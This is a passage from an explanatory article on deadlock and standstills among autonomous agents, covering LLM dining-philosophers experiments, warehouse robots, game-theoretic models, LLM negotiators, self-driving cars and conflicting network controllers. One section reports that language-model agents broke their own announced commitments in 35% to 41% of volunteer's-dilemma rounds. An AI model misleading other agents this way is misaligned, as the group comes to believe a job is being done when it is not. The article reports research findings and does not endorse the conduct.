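Every model deadlocked more often than random players, although for GPT-5.2 the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Random players rarely all take one fork each, and they often drop a fork for no reason, which also makes them miss meals. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok deadlocked more often than the random players but ate about 50% more, so the deadlock rate alone is a poor measure of how well a group did.

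A run also counts as deadlocked after a single blocked turn, even though agents can release a fork on any turn and could have cleared the block on the next. The rates therefore measure how often agents become blocked, without showing whether they could recover.

When agents act one after another, each can see what the others have just done, which breaks the symmetry. Four of the six players never deadlocked in this setting, but Claude, surprisingly, did so in 60% of runs. In those runs, about 36% of its actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini. Runs that reach the turn limit before everyone has eaten enough also count as deadlocks, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari classify Claude's failures as these timeouts, not circular waits. But the scoring is hard to reconcile with the number of meals eaten. Gemini's groups had a deadlock rate of 0% despite averaging 0.057 meals per turn, fewer than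 two in a whole run, while Claude's averaged 0.078. Claude's higher rate may reflect the scoring more than worse coordination.

### What got the agents unstuck

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one thing at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, with all agents acting at once:

| Change | Runs | Deadlock rate | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
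| Instructions give the rules but no goal | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Agents remember the last three turns | 20 | 85% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| A rule for which fork to take first | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
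| Ten agents and ten forks | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

Memory didn't help, probably because agents that have shared the same experience still have no reason to act differently from one another.

A single round of messages has a similar weakness. If all five agents announce that they will take the left fork, each learns that there is a problem but not who should give way. With three rounds, they have time to propose a plan, object and settle who goes first. The agents then did what they had announced only 76% of the time, but that was enough to avoid deadlock, which requires each of the five to hold exactly one fork.

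However, the number of rounds may not be the whole explanation. Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe the single round as taking place before anyone acts, but under their printed prompts each agent gives its message and its action in the same reply. If so, neighbours would see the first message only after making their first move. The longer discussions have separate turns for talking, and each agent is also prompted to say what it would like its neighbours to do. These discussions improve results but require four to five times as many model calls.

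The fork rule adds no overhead. Even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, and odd-numbered ones take the left. Philosophers 0 and 1 both start with the fork between them, so one of them has to wait empty-handed and the five can never hold one fork each. The rule is another form of Dijkstra's numbering. If the forks are numbered 1, 4, 2, 5 and 3 around the table, starting with the one between philosophers 0 and 1, each philosopher takes the lower-numbered fork first.

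It produced the most meals of any five-agent version but also the least equal shares. Its fairness score was 0.41, where 1 means that everyone ate equally. The fixed tie-break can explain this. Whenever the fork between philosophers 0 and 1 is free, both reach for it and philosopher 0 gets it. In the same way, philosopher 2 always gets the fork shared with philosopher 3. If all five are always hungry and follow the rule exactly, philosophers 1 and 3 never eat. A random tie-break would give them a chance to eat.

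Advising agents to sometimes wait works because they don't all wait for the same number of turns. But waiting uses up turns, so this advice produced only about half as many meals as three rounds of discussion. The advice to predict neighbours' actions includes a hint to wait if everyone is likely to reach for a fork at once, so it isn't a pure test of reasoning about others.

Ten agents deadlock less often because all ten have to hold exactly one fork at the same time. How much this should help depends on when jams occur. A rough estimate comes from treating the larger table as two independent groups of five. If 90% of groups jammed on their first move, both would jam 81% of the time. If each group had about a 7% risk of jamming on every turn, the risk for ten agents would be about 0.5% per turn, or 15% over a run, which is close to the 10% observed. Random play also deadlocked less often,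 with the rate falling from 13.3% to 0%, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the agents coordinated better. Each extra agent also brought an extra fork, so the result doesn't show that larger groups share a fixed resource more easily.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. Their changes to Gemini's instructions and messages show that the protocol matters a great deal, but the model matters too, since deadlock rates under the same protocol ranged from 25% to 90% across models. They tested the remedies only on Gemini, except for the larger table, which they also tried with Llama. The samples are small, and a result of 0 in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Newer models have replaced all five, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the proof for a fixed order still applies to any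 agents that follow that order.

### Robots in narrow aisles

Floor space is a resource for robots. A robot always occupies the spot where it stands and can't leave until another is free, so no rule can stop it from holding one spot while it waits for the next. Two robots that meet head-on in a single-lane aisle are stuck unless one reverses.

A warehouse can prevent such meetings by making its aisles one-way, but this doesn't rule out every deadlock. Coffman and colleagues describe cars that all travel the same way around a square until they block every corner and each waits for the space ahead. A warehouse can also avoid meetings with a signal that admits one robot at a time, or let robots meet and then send one back.

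Müller reports simulations of all three strategies, with six layouts, three to nine vehicles, and aisles 15, 30 or 45 metres long. There were 252 combinations, each with ten runs of eight simulated hours. No strategy was best in every case. Prevention generally moved fewer goods than avoidance, and in one layout its throughput fell once there were more than about five to seven vehicles, because they spent so long waiting. With recovery, the vehicles got into hundreds of deadlocks in eight hours, and each led to a detour of about 20 metres. Even so, their average waits in longer aisles were shorter than under avoidance.

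In further simulations that included vehicle breakdowns, seven vehicles using avoidance moved up to 120 loads an hour when breakdowns were rare and short. Prevention did not reach that rate even with ten vehicles. Eliminating deadlocks can therefore reduce deliveries more than the deadlocks would. If the global objective is to deliver goods, a planner should compare methods by deliveries rather than by the number of deadlocks.

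Müller also tested whether robots could learn to handle deadlocks through reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour to earn rewards. The robots moved on grids, the smallest of which had a corridor with one side bay where a robot had to pull in to let another pass. The larger grids represented warehouses and a production hall. Each robot could stay put or move one square in any of four directions. It earned 0.5 points the first time it reached its goal, earned another point if all the robots were at their goals at once, and lost a point for a collision. The shared bonus gave a robot that had already arrived a reason to move out of another's way.

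In the first of three versions, a single controller saw the whole grid and moved every robot. In the second, the robots trained and acted separately, each seeing only its own position, its goal and the squares around it. In the third, they trained together but acted separately, with the same limited view.

Müller compared the learners with two established kinds of path planner. One considers every combination of the robots' moves at each step, 625 for four robots and nearly 10 million for ten. The other plans each robot's route separately, looks for clashes, and replans with one of the robots barred from the disputed square at the time of the clash.

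In complex, congested layouts, learning outperformed the rule-based methods, especially when robots trained together and acted separately. In simpler or roomier layouts, the rule-based methods remained competitive and needed less computing. These results come from simulations, in which every robot moves exactly as instructed. Learning has no guarantee like the one proved for a fixed order, so a warehouse that relies on it still needs a way to free robots that get stuck.

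## Strategic deadlock: waiting for someone else to act

In a strategic deadlock, at least one agent could end the standstill, but each prefers that another do it. When two robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle, for example, both can move again once one reverses, but only the one that reverses loses time. If the robots belong to different companies, each may wait for the other to back out. How long the standstill lasts depends on what each agent gains or loses by waiting.

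### The war of attrition

In the war of attrition, two agents want the same prize, worth V, and each loses c for every unit of time it waits. The first to give up leaves the prize to the other, and neither recovers what it lost by waiting. According to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced this model to analyse animal contests won by whichever animal persists longer.

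The two agents cannot both settle on the same fixed waiting time. If both plan to wait ten minutes, either could win by waiting slightly longer. If ten minutes of waiting costs more than the prize is worth, either would do better to leave at once. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent therefore gives way at a random moment. Let λ be the rate at which the other agent gives way, so that it does so with probability λ·dt in a short interval dt. Waiting through the interval costs c·dt and wins the prize with probability λ·dt. An agent has no reason to prefer either waiting or leaving when

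λV = c, or λ = c/V

If both agents give way at this rate, the first does so after V/(2c) on average. Each agent spends V/2 on waiting and has an even chance of winning a prize worth V, so its expected payoff is zero. Together they spend as much on waiting as the prize is worth.

Suppose reversing in the aisle delays a robot by 60 seconds, so making the other robot reverse is worth V = 60, and each second of waiting loses one second, so c = 1. The average standstill lasts 30 seconds, and about one in seven lasts longer than a minute. On average, the robots lose 30 seconds each by waiting and one loses another 60 by reversing, for a total of 120. The total would have been 60 if one had reversed immediately.

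*Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) extends the result to contests in which conditions change randomly while the players wait. On average, two players with equal endurance still gain nothing from the contest compared with planning their exit alone.

The game also has equilibria without delay, in which one agent would wait as long as necessary and the other gives way at once. A convention such as "the northbound robot goes first" selects one of them. But each owner wants the other's robot to give way, so the owners may disagree about the convention for the same reason that their robots block the aisle.

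### Chicken and the vehicle that always yields

In the war of attrition, the cost of holding out builds up gradually. In the game of chicken, it arrives all at once. Two drivers approach each other, and they crash if neither yields. Suppose a driver who holds course while the other yields saves V, a crash costs each driver K, and yielding is worth zero. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver holds course with probability

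p = V/(V + K)

If V is 2 seconds and K is equivalent to 100 seconds, each driver holds course about 2% of the time. Both hold course in 0.04% of encounters, while in 96% both yield and then face the same choice again. Making a crash more serious therefore makes crashes rarer but standstills more common.

If a vehicle always yields, pedestrians learn that they can step in front of it at any time, so in a crowd it may hardly move. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes this as a form of the freezing robot problem. Li and colleagues expect the same to happen between cars, since a car could learn to drive more boldly if others give way.

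In Sequential Chicken, the model that Soni and Fox used, a vehicle can yield most of the time but not always. The vehicle and the pedestrian each choose between fast and slow at every step as they approach the crossing point. In equilibrium, the probability of slowing rises towards one half as they get closer, so slowing is never certain. If just one of them slows, the other goes first. The small chance that the vehicle won't slow gives pedestrians a reason to let it pass sometimes.

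Soni and Fox tried this with a real vehicle and 27 volunteers, who each crossed in front of it 20 times. The vehicle moved at up to 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger held a switch that could stop it. The researchers recorded 572 moments at which the two were on course to meet, and the vehicle eventually went first in 43% of these cases. As the model predicts, pedestrians almost never yielded 4 metres from the crossing point, but almost all had yielded by the time they were close to it.

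However, the best fit to the pedestrians' behaviour implied that they considered a collision no worse than a delay of 3 seconds, whereas the vehicle's calculations used 100 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding an intrusion on their personal space more than an injury. The low speed and the passenger's switch also made the danger less credible. The vehicle made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been testing the passenger. The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much freezing the strategy prevents.

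### The volunteer's dilemma

A standstill can also occur because a job needs only one agent. Suppose several coding agents share a set of automated tests that has stopped working. Repairing it takes one agent an hour and saves every agent, including the one repairing it, two hours. Each agent would rather repair the tests than leave them broken, but would most like another agent to do it.

In this volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer pays c and all n agents gain V if at least one volunteers. Let q be the probability that an agent does nothing. Volunteering earns V − c for certain. Doing nothing earns V unless all the other n − 1 agents also do nothing, so its expected payoff is V(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In the symmetric equilibrium, the two payoffs are equal, which gives

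qⁿ⁻¹ = c/V

The chance that nobody acts is qⁿ, or (c/V)^(n/(n−1)). For the repair, c/V is 0.5:

| Number of agents | Chance that each agent acts | Chance that nobody acts | Share of the best total payoff kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| 4 | 21% | 40% | 57% |
| 8 | 9% | 45% | 53% |
| 16 | 5% | 48% | 52% |

Adding agents who could all do the job makes it less likely to get done. More than one agent may still do it, because the agents choose independently. With 16 agents, exactly one volunteers in 36% of cases and two or more do so in 16%. However, the failure rate never exceeds c/V, the ratio of what a volunteer gives up to what each member gains, so a group of any size will usually do the job when that ratio is small.

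Experiments on people support only part of this theory. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, as the theory predicts, but the job typically doesn't go undone more often. People in large groups evidently volunteer more than the formula predicts.

The evidence on language models is more limited. *Coopshift* (2026), which tests them on a three-player version, notes that the rate of volunteering doesn't measure how well a group does, since extra volunteers give up some of their own payoff without helping the group. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), one model sought information less often as its team grew, while another still did so 96% of the time in a team of ten.

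Agents could try to prevent this deadlock by announcing what they will do, but *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that nine models broke their announcements in this game at an average rate of 35% to 41%, with no trend as group size rose from three to ten. Some broken announcements could help the group, for example if an agent said it would do nothing and then volunteered after hearing that nobody else would. But if the only announced volunteer backs out, the job may go undone while every other agent believes that someone is doing it.

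The formula applies when all agents choose once, at the same time. When agents can check later whether the job is done, they have another reason to wait, because someone else may act in the meantime. The dilemma then becomes a war of attrition with more than two players.

### Bargaining with private limits and vetoes

Agents may also fail to reach a deal that would benefit all of them. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gives the example of a seller who will accept no less than $225,000 and a buyer who will pay up to $235,000. Any price between the two leaves both better off. They could split the difference if each knew the other's limit, but the limits are private, and each side gets a better price by making its limit look less generous than it is.

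In a variation on the example, this can prevent a sale. Suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $225,000 to $245,000, and can name one final price. Asking for $225,000 guarantees a sale but earns the seller nothing. The seller's average gain is highest at $235,000, a price that half of buyers would refuse. Each refusal loses a deal that both sides would have preferred to no deal. The average joint gain falls from $10,000 to $7,500, although neither party has made a mistake.

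If the buyer and seller can keep making offers, delay partly replaces refusal. A buyer with a low limit has less to lose from waiting, so it can hold out to show that its limit really is low. A buyer with a high limit may imitate this for a while, and both sides lose from the delay.

A deal is harder to reach when more parties can veto it. If each party independently has a 90% chance of accepting, a deal that needs two acceptances succeeds 81% of the time, one that needs five 59% and one that needs ten 35%. A party with a veto can also hold out for better terms after the others have agreed, and if several try this, they are in a war of attrition.

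### How to tell strategy from caution or habit

From outside, an agent that is holding out for an advantage can look the same as one that is afraid of a collision, or one that always lets others go first. These explanations imply different remedies. They also predict different responses when something about the situation changes:

| Explanation | Why the agent waits | What should make it act |
|---|---|---|
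| Excessive caution | It cannot rule out an accident or an error | Reliable information that acting is safe |
| Trained habit | Its training or instructions favour a response such as deferring or making a counter-offer | Different training or instructions, with the same stakes |
| Strategy | It expects to gain if another agent acts first | A higher cost of waiting, or proof that nobody else will act |

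Researchers can run such tests by replacing the other agents with programs that follow fixed rules. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) does this in a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must jointly contribute enough to avoid a likely loss. Because the partners' behaviour is fixed, the researchers can calculate the best response exactly. In the volunteer's dilemma, a strategic agent should act if its partners never do and hold back if one of them always does, so an agent that behaves the same way in both cases is following a habit.

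The agents' goals can sometimes rule out strategic waiting without a further test. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 often waited in the dining philosophers experiments, but this is unlikely to have been strategic because all the agents had the same goal.

### Vehicles that stop for each other

Self-driving cars sometimes block a junction because each stops to let the other pass. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for such cases in simulation. The program adjusts the cars' routes and starting times so that they reach the same spot at the same time, then draws a wait-for graph from their predicted paths. The tests covered a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. In each test, the same driving software controlled every self-driving car.

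The researchers tested two systems. Roach uses reinforcement learning, while OpenCDA has rules for cooperation and lets cars exchange messages. The table shows average numbers of deadlocks, added up over the four road layouts. Each search ran for two hours:

| Driving system | Random scenarios, confirmed by people | Guided search, flagged by the program | Guided search, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
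| Roach | 5.4 | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | 21.8 | 122.8 | 48.2 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude from the flagged cases that Roach cooperates better, even though only OpenCDA's cars communicate. But people confirmed almost the same number of deadlocks for both systems in the guided search. The random scenarios support the conclusion better, provided that both systems got through a similar number of them in two hours. None of the figures measures how often deadlocks would occur in ordinary traffic, since the guided search looks for them.

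Excessive caution explains these cases best. In one, a car going straight stopped for a car turning left, which had also stopped. In another, a car slowed down to join a group on a motorway while the group's leader slowed down to avoid it. A car holding out for an advantage would have moved as soon as the other stopped, but these cars stayed where they were. Faulty sensors cannot explain the deadlock either, because the simulator gave each car the true positions of the others. One test would be to tell one car, reliably, that the other will remain stationary. If it still didn't move, the cause would be a fixed habit rather than uncertainty about the other car's plans.

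A vehicle may stop out of caution even when the other driver isn't waiting for it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test vehicle that stopped in the middle of a junction while turning left on a green light, blocking traffic, because it predicted that a car on the crossing road would run a red light. A better prediction would have prevented the blockage.

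In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic signals across the city, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop when unsure what to do. According to Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask the company to confirm it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited too long for an answer.

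Each car's request for confirmation was a reasonable precaution, but together the requests overloaded the service that answered them. How long a car waited therefore depended on other cars' requests as well as its own. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo planned an update to let its cars cross such junctions "more decisively". If cars that need fewer confirmations keep moving in a similar power cut, that would support this explanation.

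Some apparent standoffs have simpler causes. Earlier that month, a video showed three Waymo cars blocking a dead-end street in San Francisco. Waymo said, in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, that two of them had touched at low speed while turning around. The third could not get past. In November 2026, a Tesla Cybercab got stuck between two Waymos in Austin. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, attributes this to a Waymo that had turned into the wrong lane. Neither incident is evidence that the cars were competing to go first.

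### Automated negotiators that fail to settle

Language models sometimes reach agreement but take too long to do so. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had them bargain over supply contracts with private information. They agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and delay reduced their share of the possible gains to 66.2%. Ideally rational bargainers would have taken 1.25 rounds and kept 96.4%. That benchmark already includes any delay that private information makes worthwhile, so optimal strategy doesn't explain the extra rounds.

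Agents' instructions can stop them from reaching a deal. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of a small model, Gemma3-12B, divide up road space. One represented self-driving cars and the other human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both claimed a share of the road, and they had a deal if the claims added up to no more than 100%. Each round of delay reduced the value of the outcome by 10%. Overall, they agreed in 69.4% of 1,080 trials. Pairs told to maximise their own share agreed in about 30% of trials without background knowledge of traffic and 32% with it, while pairs told to be fair agreed in 100% and 99%.

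If the agents failed to agree, they received shares in proportion to their traffic, at the fifth-round value. Agreeing on the same shares in the first round would have given both 52% more value. Yet in one failed negotiation, their combined claims rose every round, from 105% to 142%. In a war of attrition, an agent may gain by holding firm, but raising its claim only makes a deal harder to reach. The agents therefore seem to have been following an instruction to be aggressive more than using a good strategy to get road space. Zhou and colleagues used the same 10% penalty throughout. Varying it would help separate the two explanations, because strategic agents should settle sooner when the penalty is larger.

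Some reported failures come from the way a study is set up. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), the main pair of models missed 51% of feasible deals with one message format and 81% with another, with the same stakes. With the second format, one pair reached the turn limit in 106 of 119 negotiations and another pair never did, so a higher limit might have helped the first pair but not the second. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) records whether a negotiation ended because an agent rejected the deal, its counterpart walked away or time ran out. It also includes cases where no price suits both sides, and counts agreement in those cases as a failure.

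Software that reads the transcripts can make mistakes too. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checked the three failures its software had counted in 30 negotiations. Two were actually agreements, one of them missed because the agent never wrote "ACCEPT".

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) reports the most extreme failure rate. Five agents shared up to 15 turns to negotiate a regulation, after which an authority would decide anything unresolved. On each turn, one agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-offer or leave. In 314 of 315 runs without a structured notebook, the agents left the decision to the authority. Switching on the models' built-in reasoning did not change this. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-offer on every turn of every run. DeepSeek V3.2 made varied moves and often softened its position, but it never reached a deal either.

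Agreement became common (141 of 180 runs) when each agent kept private notes on concessions, open issues and the other parties. Longer replies, notes on other subjects and free-form reflection did not help. A ready-made summary of how far each party had softened its position did not help either, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the main cause of the deadlock.

Andric also ran simple programs without a language model under the same rules:

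| Program's rule | Agreements in 15 runs |
|---|---|
| Concede more as the deadline approaches | 14 |
| Accept once the terms are good enough | 7 |
| Concede only after someone else has | 0 |
| Never concede | 0 |

The third program is the purest case of strategic deadlock, since every agent will move once another has but none will move first. Andric compares DeepSeek's behaviour to this program and GPT-5.2's to the one that never concedes.

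Holding out might still have been the best strategy, because there was no penalty for leaving the decision to the authority. Andric argues against this because the scripted agents could agree under the same deadline. That shows a deal was possible, but not that it was better for the agents, whose goals had no numerical payoffs. The notebook is stronger evidence that habit caused the deadlock, since writing notes changed the outcome without changing the stakes. A more direct test would give each issue a value and penalize the agents for every issue they leave to the authority. If they still made counter-offers until time ran out, even though they would clearly score higher by settling, strategy could not explain the deadlock.

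## Controllers that share one network

Automatic controllers that act on the same system don't need each other's agreement, so each can keep acting while another undoes its work. This differs from negotiation, where one party can hold out because nothing happens until the parties agree.

### Two targets for one room

Suppose an office has a heater that aims for 24 degrees and an air conditioner that aims for 20. Each measures the temperature T and keeps adding effort in proportion to its error, the gap between T and its own target. Let h be the heat that the heater supplies, c the heat that the air conditioner removes, and k the strength of each machine's response. Then

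dh/dt = k(24 − T)

dc/dt = k(T − 20)

The temperature depends on the net heat, h − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(h − c)/dt = 2k(22 − T)

Net heat therefore rises when the room is below 22 degrees and falls when it is above. A single machine with a target of 22 would behave in the same way, and the room settles at 22, perhaps after a few swings. Adding the two equations gives

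d(h + c)/dt = 4k

T has dropped out, so while both machines are running, their combined effort grows at the same rate at any temperature. At 22 degrees, each machine still has an error of 2 degrees, so each keeps adding 2k of effort per minute, which cancels what the other adds.

The growth stops only when the equipment reaches its limits. Suppose k is 10 watts per degree per minute, the outside temperature is also 22 degrees, and each machine can move up to 3 kilowatts of heat. Both start from zero and reach full power after 150 minutes. The heater then supplies 3 kilowatts, the air conditioner removes 3 kilowatts, and the room stays at 22 degrees, where it would have been with both switched off. The temperature record looks normal, so the fault can be detected only from the electricity bill.

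If the air conditioner can remove only 2 kilowatts, it reaches its limit after 100 minutes, and the heater then heats the room to 24 degrees. Suppose the room loses 100 watts for each degree above the outside temperature. The heater could hold 24 degrees by itself with 200 watts, but it needs 2,200 watts while the air conditioner is running at its limit. The more powerful machine determines the temperature, regardless of what the people in the office prefer.

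The machines accumulate effort so that they can reach their targets. If a heater's output were only proportional to its error, it would always stop short of its target on a cold day, because it would need some error to produce any heat. With two proportional machines, the waste would level off instead of growing. Accumulation also makes the conflict harder to end. If someone switches off the heater when both machines are at 3 kilowatts, the air conditioner starts to reduce its output only once the room is below 20 degrees, so the room gets much colder than either target.

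Each supplier can also pull the temperature towards its own target by making its machine respond more strongly. If the heater responds three times as strongly as the air conditioner, the room settles at 23, where the heater's error of 1 degree balances the air conditioner's error of 3. If the air conditioner's supplier then triples its machine's response too, the room returns to 22 and both efforts grow three times as fast as at first. The agents that polled a job queue ever more often had the same incentive.

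Swapping the targets would remove the conflict, because a heater set to 20 and an air conditioner set to 24 both reduce their output to zero when the temperature is between the two. Comparing the settings is therefore enough to find this fault before switching the machines on.

Many conflicts are harder to find. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conflicts that can be found by inspecting the agents' goals and plans from those that emerge only in operation. If one instruction limits a mobile-phone cell to less than 5 megabits per second and another demands more than 8, a program can detect the contradiction in advance. But if one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage and a power-saving feature elsewhere cancels the improvement, neither instruction looks wrong. Janz and colleagues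 consider this second kind the most difficult because the clash exists only in the running system.

### Control programs on a mobile network

Mobile networks have both kinds of conflict. A radio access network consists of the base stations that connect phones to an operator's network. Each station serves one or more areas called cells. In Open RAN, or O-RAN, an operator can install control programs from different companies on the same base stations. Programs called xApps make decisions on a timescale of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and slower ones are called rApps. Each program adjusts settings such as transmit power to improve its own measure, which might be coverage, energy use or dropped calls.

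The O-RAN Alliance, the industry consortium that specifies the design, divides conflicts between these programs into three types: direct, indirect and implicit. The direct and implicit examples below come from *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers. The indirect example comes from *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024).

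| Type | What the programs do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Change the same setting | A load balancer lowers a handover setting to move phones out of a crowded cell, while another program raises it because phones are switching cells too early |
| Indirect | Change different settings that have a known link | A load balancer moves phones to another cell, and an energy-saving program switches that cell off |
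| Implicit | Change different settings whose link nobody has identified | A coverage program tilts an antenna, which changes the cell's area and so the load that a load balancer has to spread |

In a direct conflict, two programs write different values to the same setting, and the later write overrides the earlier one. The overridden program doesn't detect the intended effect, so it writes its value again in the next cycle. The two can end up in a livelock, with the setting changing back and forth indefinitely.

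In the indirect example, the conflict depends on the order of actions as well as on goals. *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026) describes a design in which an energy-saving program picks a cell whose load has fallen below a threshold. A traffic-steering program then moves the remaining phones to other cells, and the empty cell switches off. A load balancer that has no information about this plan may select the emptying cell as the best place to send more phones.

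The line between indirect and implicit conflicts is unclear. Brach del Prever and colleagues draw it according to whether anyone can observe the link between the settings. *ZODIAC* (2026) instead defines an implicit conflict as one in which each program stays within its own limits but together they break a hidden limit of the whole system. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes the official definitions as unclear and the difference as hard to understand. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) counts as implicit a case in which one program changes a cell's bandwidth, which changes the number of blocks of spectrum that another can share out. An engineer could work out that link in advance, so others might call the conflict indirect.

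Under the first definition, a conflict's type depends partly on what the operator knows. The antenna conflict stops being implicit once an engineer records that tilt affects load, even though nothing in the network has changed. A program that checks a list of known links can catch direct and indirect conflicts but will miss implicit ones.

Such conflicts first drew attention before O-RAN, in 4G networks, where a single supplier usually wrote all the control functions and could list how they interacted. An O-RAN operator may have to combine programs from makers who keep the inner workings private. The programs also run at different speeds, so an xApp can contradict an rApp's policy many times before the rApp next updates it. According to the survey by Wadud and colleagues, researchers still lack labelled data on real conflicts and tests that follow an implicit conflict from start to finish.

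### Experiments on shared radio settings

Brach del Prever and colleagues ran two control programs, called xApps, on an O-RAN testbed. One was designed to maximise download speed for a group of users, and the other to save energy. Both controlled how many of the 50 available blocks of spectrum the group received. When each ran alone, the speed program achieved a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the energy program kept the allocation to about 5 blocks. When they ran together, the allocation swung up and down. Download speed was about half that of the speed program alone, and the group used more spectrum than under the energy program alone.

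Brach del Prever and colleagues conclude that the result defeated both programs' aims. But these two comparisons alone don't prove that the conflict wasted anything, because any compromise would also be slower than the fastest setting and use more spectrum than the setting that uses the least. The swings are better evidence of a problem. A test that held the number of blocks steady at the same average would show how much the swings reduced speed.

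In other tests, users lost 16% of their download speed even when the programs had similar goals, and conflicting goals reduced performance by up to 30%. How badly programs conflict also depends on traffic. When few people are online, even a program that maximises speed needs little spectrum, so it hardly conflicts with one that saves energy. Brach del Prever and colleagues therefore test each program in a sandbox under various conditions and use the results to predict how badly a combination will conflict. An operator can then accept pairs with small predicted losses instead of banning every pair that shares a setting.

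*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) examines conflicts that have already begun, using a simulation of 13 base stations and 117 devices. A coverage program requested more transmit power when the signal was weak, while an energy-saving program requested less. The triage method predicts the signal strength that would result from both requests and allows for the error in that prediction.

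Suppose one program requests 1 decibel more power and the other requests 1 decibel less. The requests cancel out, so the method predicts no change in the signal. In calibration runs, 95% of predictions were within 3.36 decibels of the actual signal. The operator's minimum is −95 dBm, on a scale where numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal. If the signal is at least −91.64, it should not fall below the minimum even if the prediction is off by 3.36, so the method allows both requests. If the signal is below −98.36, it would probably stay too weak even if the prediction were 3.36 too low, so the method blocks or shrinks the power cut. In between, the method delays the cut for up to two half-second cycles while it waits for a new measurement. If the signal is still in this range after that, at −92.5 for example, the method allows 14% of the cut.

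The researchers compared this method with doing nothing and with a fixed rule that always gave priority to the coverage program:

| Policy | Throughput (megabits per second) | Energy (joules) | Decisions with the signal below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

Energy use was highest with no intervention, even though this was the only policy that allowed every power cut the energy-saving program requested. Fixed priority raised throughput by 12% and triage raised it by another 4%, so most of the improvement came from having any rule. Triage saved little energy, using 2.6% less than no intervention and 0.7% less than fixed priority.

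Wadud and colleagues also report 30% fewer interventions than under fixed priority, but this figure excludes postponements. In a run with 400 conflicts, triage fully intervened in 280, postponed the power cut in 101 and let both requests through unchanged in 19. Postponing the power cut also changes what the energy-saving program can do. If postponements count as interventions, the reduction is less than 5%.

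Fixed priority always overrode the energy-saving program, yet it left the signal too weak more often than triage, which allowed some of the program's cuts. The rules alone don't easily explain this result. The simulation covers only one direct conflict, and its simple prediction ignores obstacles that weaken the signal. Even under the best policy, the signal was below the operator's minimum in more than half of all decisions.

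### Routes between independent networks

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of networks run by separate companies, universities and other organisations. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours the route it is using to a destination, and each neighbour selects from the routes it receives according to its operator's preferences, which are usually private. Operators may prefer a longer route because it is cheaper or more secure.

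In selfish routing, drivers always settle, because every switch that saves a driver time lowers the potential Φ. Internet routes may never settle. Wang, Schapira and Rexford (2009), in *Neighbor-Specific BGP*, give an example with three networks around one destination, known as a "Bad Gadget". Each network has a direct route to the destination but would rather go through one of its neighbours:

- Network 1 prefers to go through network 3.
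- Network 2 prefers to go through network 1.
- Network 3 prefers to go through network 2.

The preferred route is available only while that neighbour is using its own direct route, since longer routes are not allowed. In a stable state, each network would therefore go direct exactly when its preferred neighbour does not. Direct and indirect routes would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks. Whatever routes they start with, at least one network has a reason to switch:

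| Latest change | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Through 3 | Direct | Direct |
| 3 switches to its preferred route | No route | Direct | Through 2 |
| 1 falls back on its direct route | Direct | Direct | Through 2 |
| 2 switches to its preferred route | Direct | Through 1 | No route |
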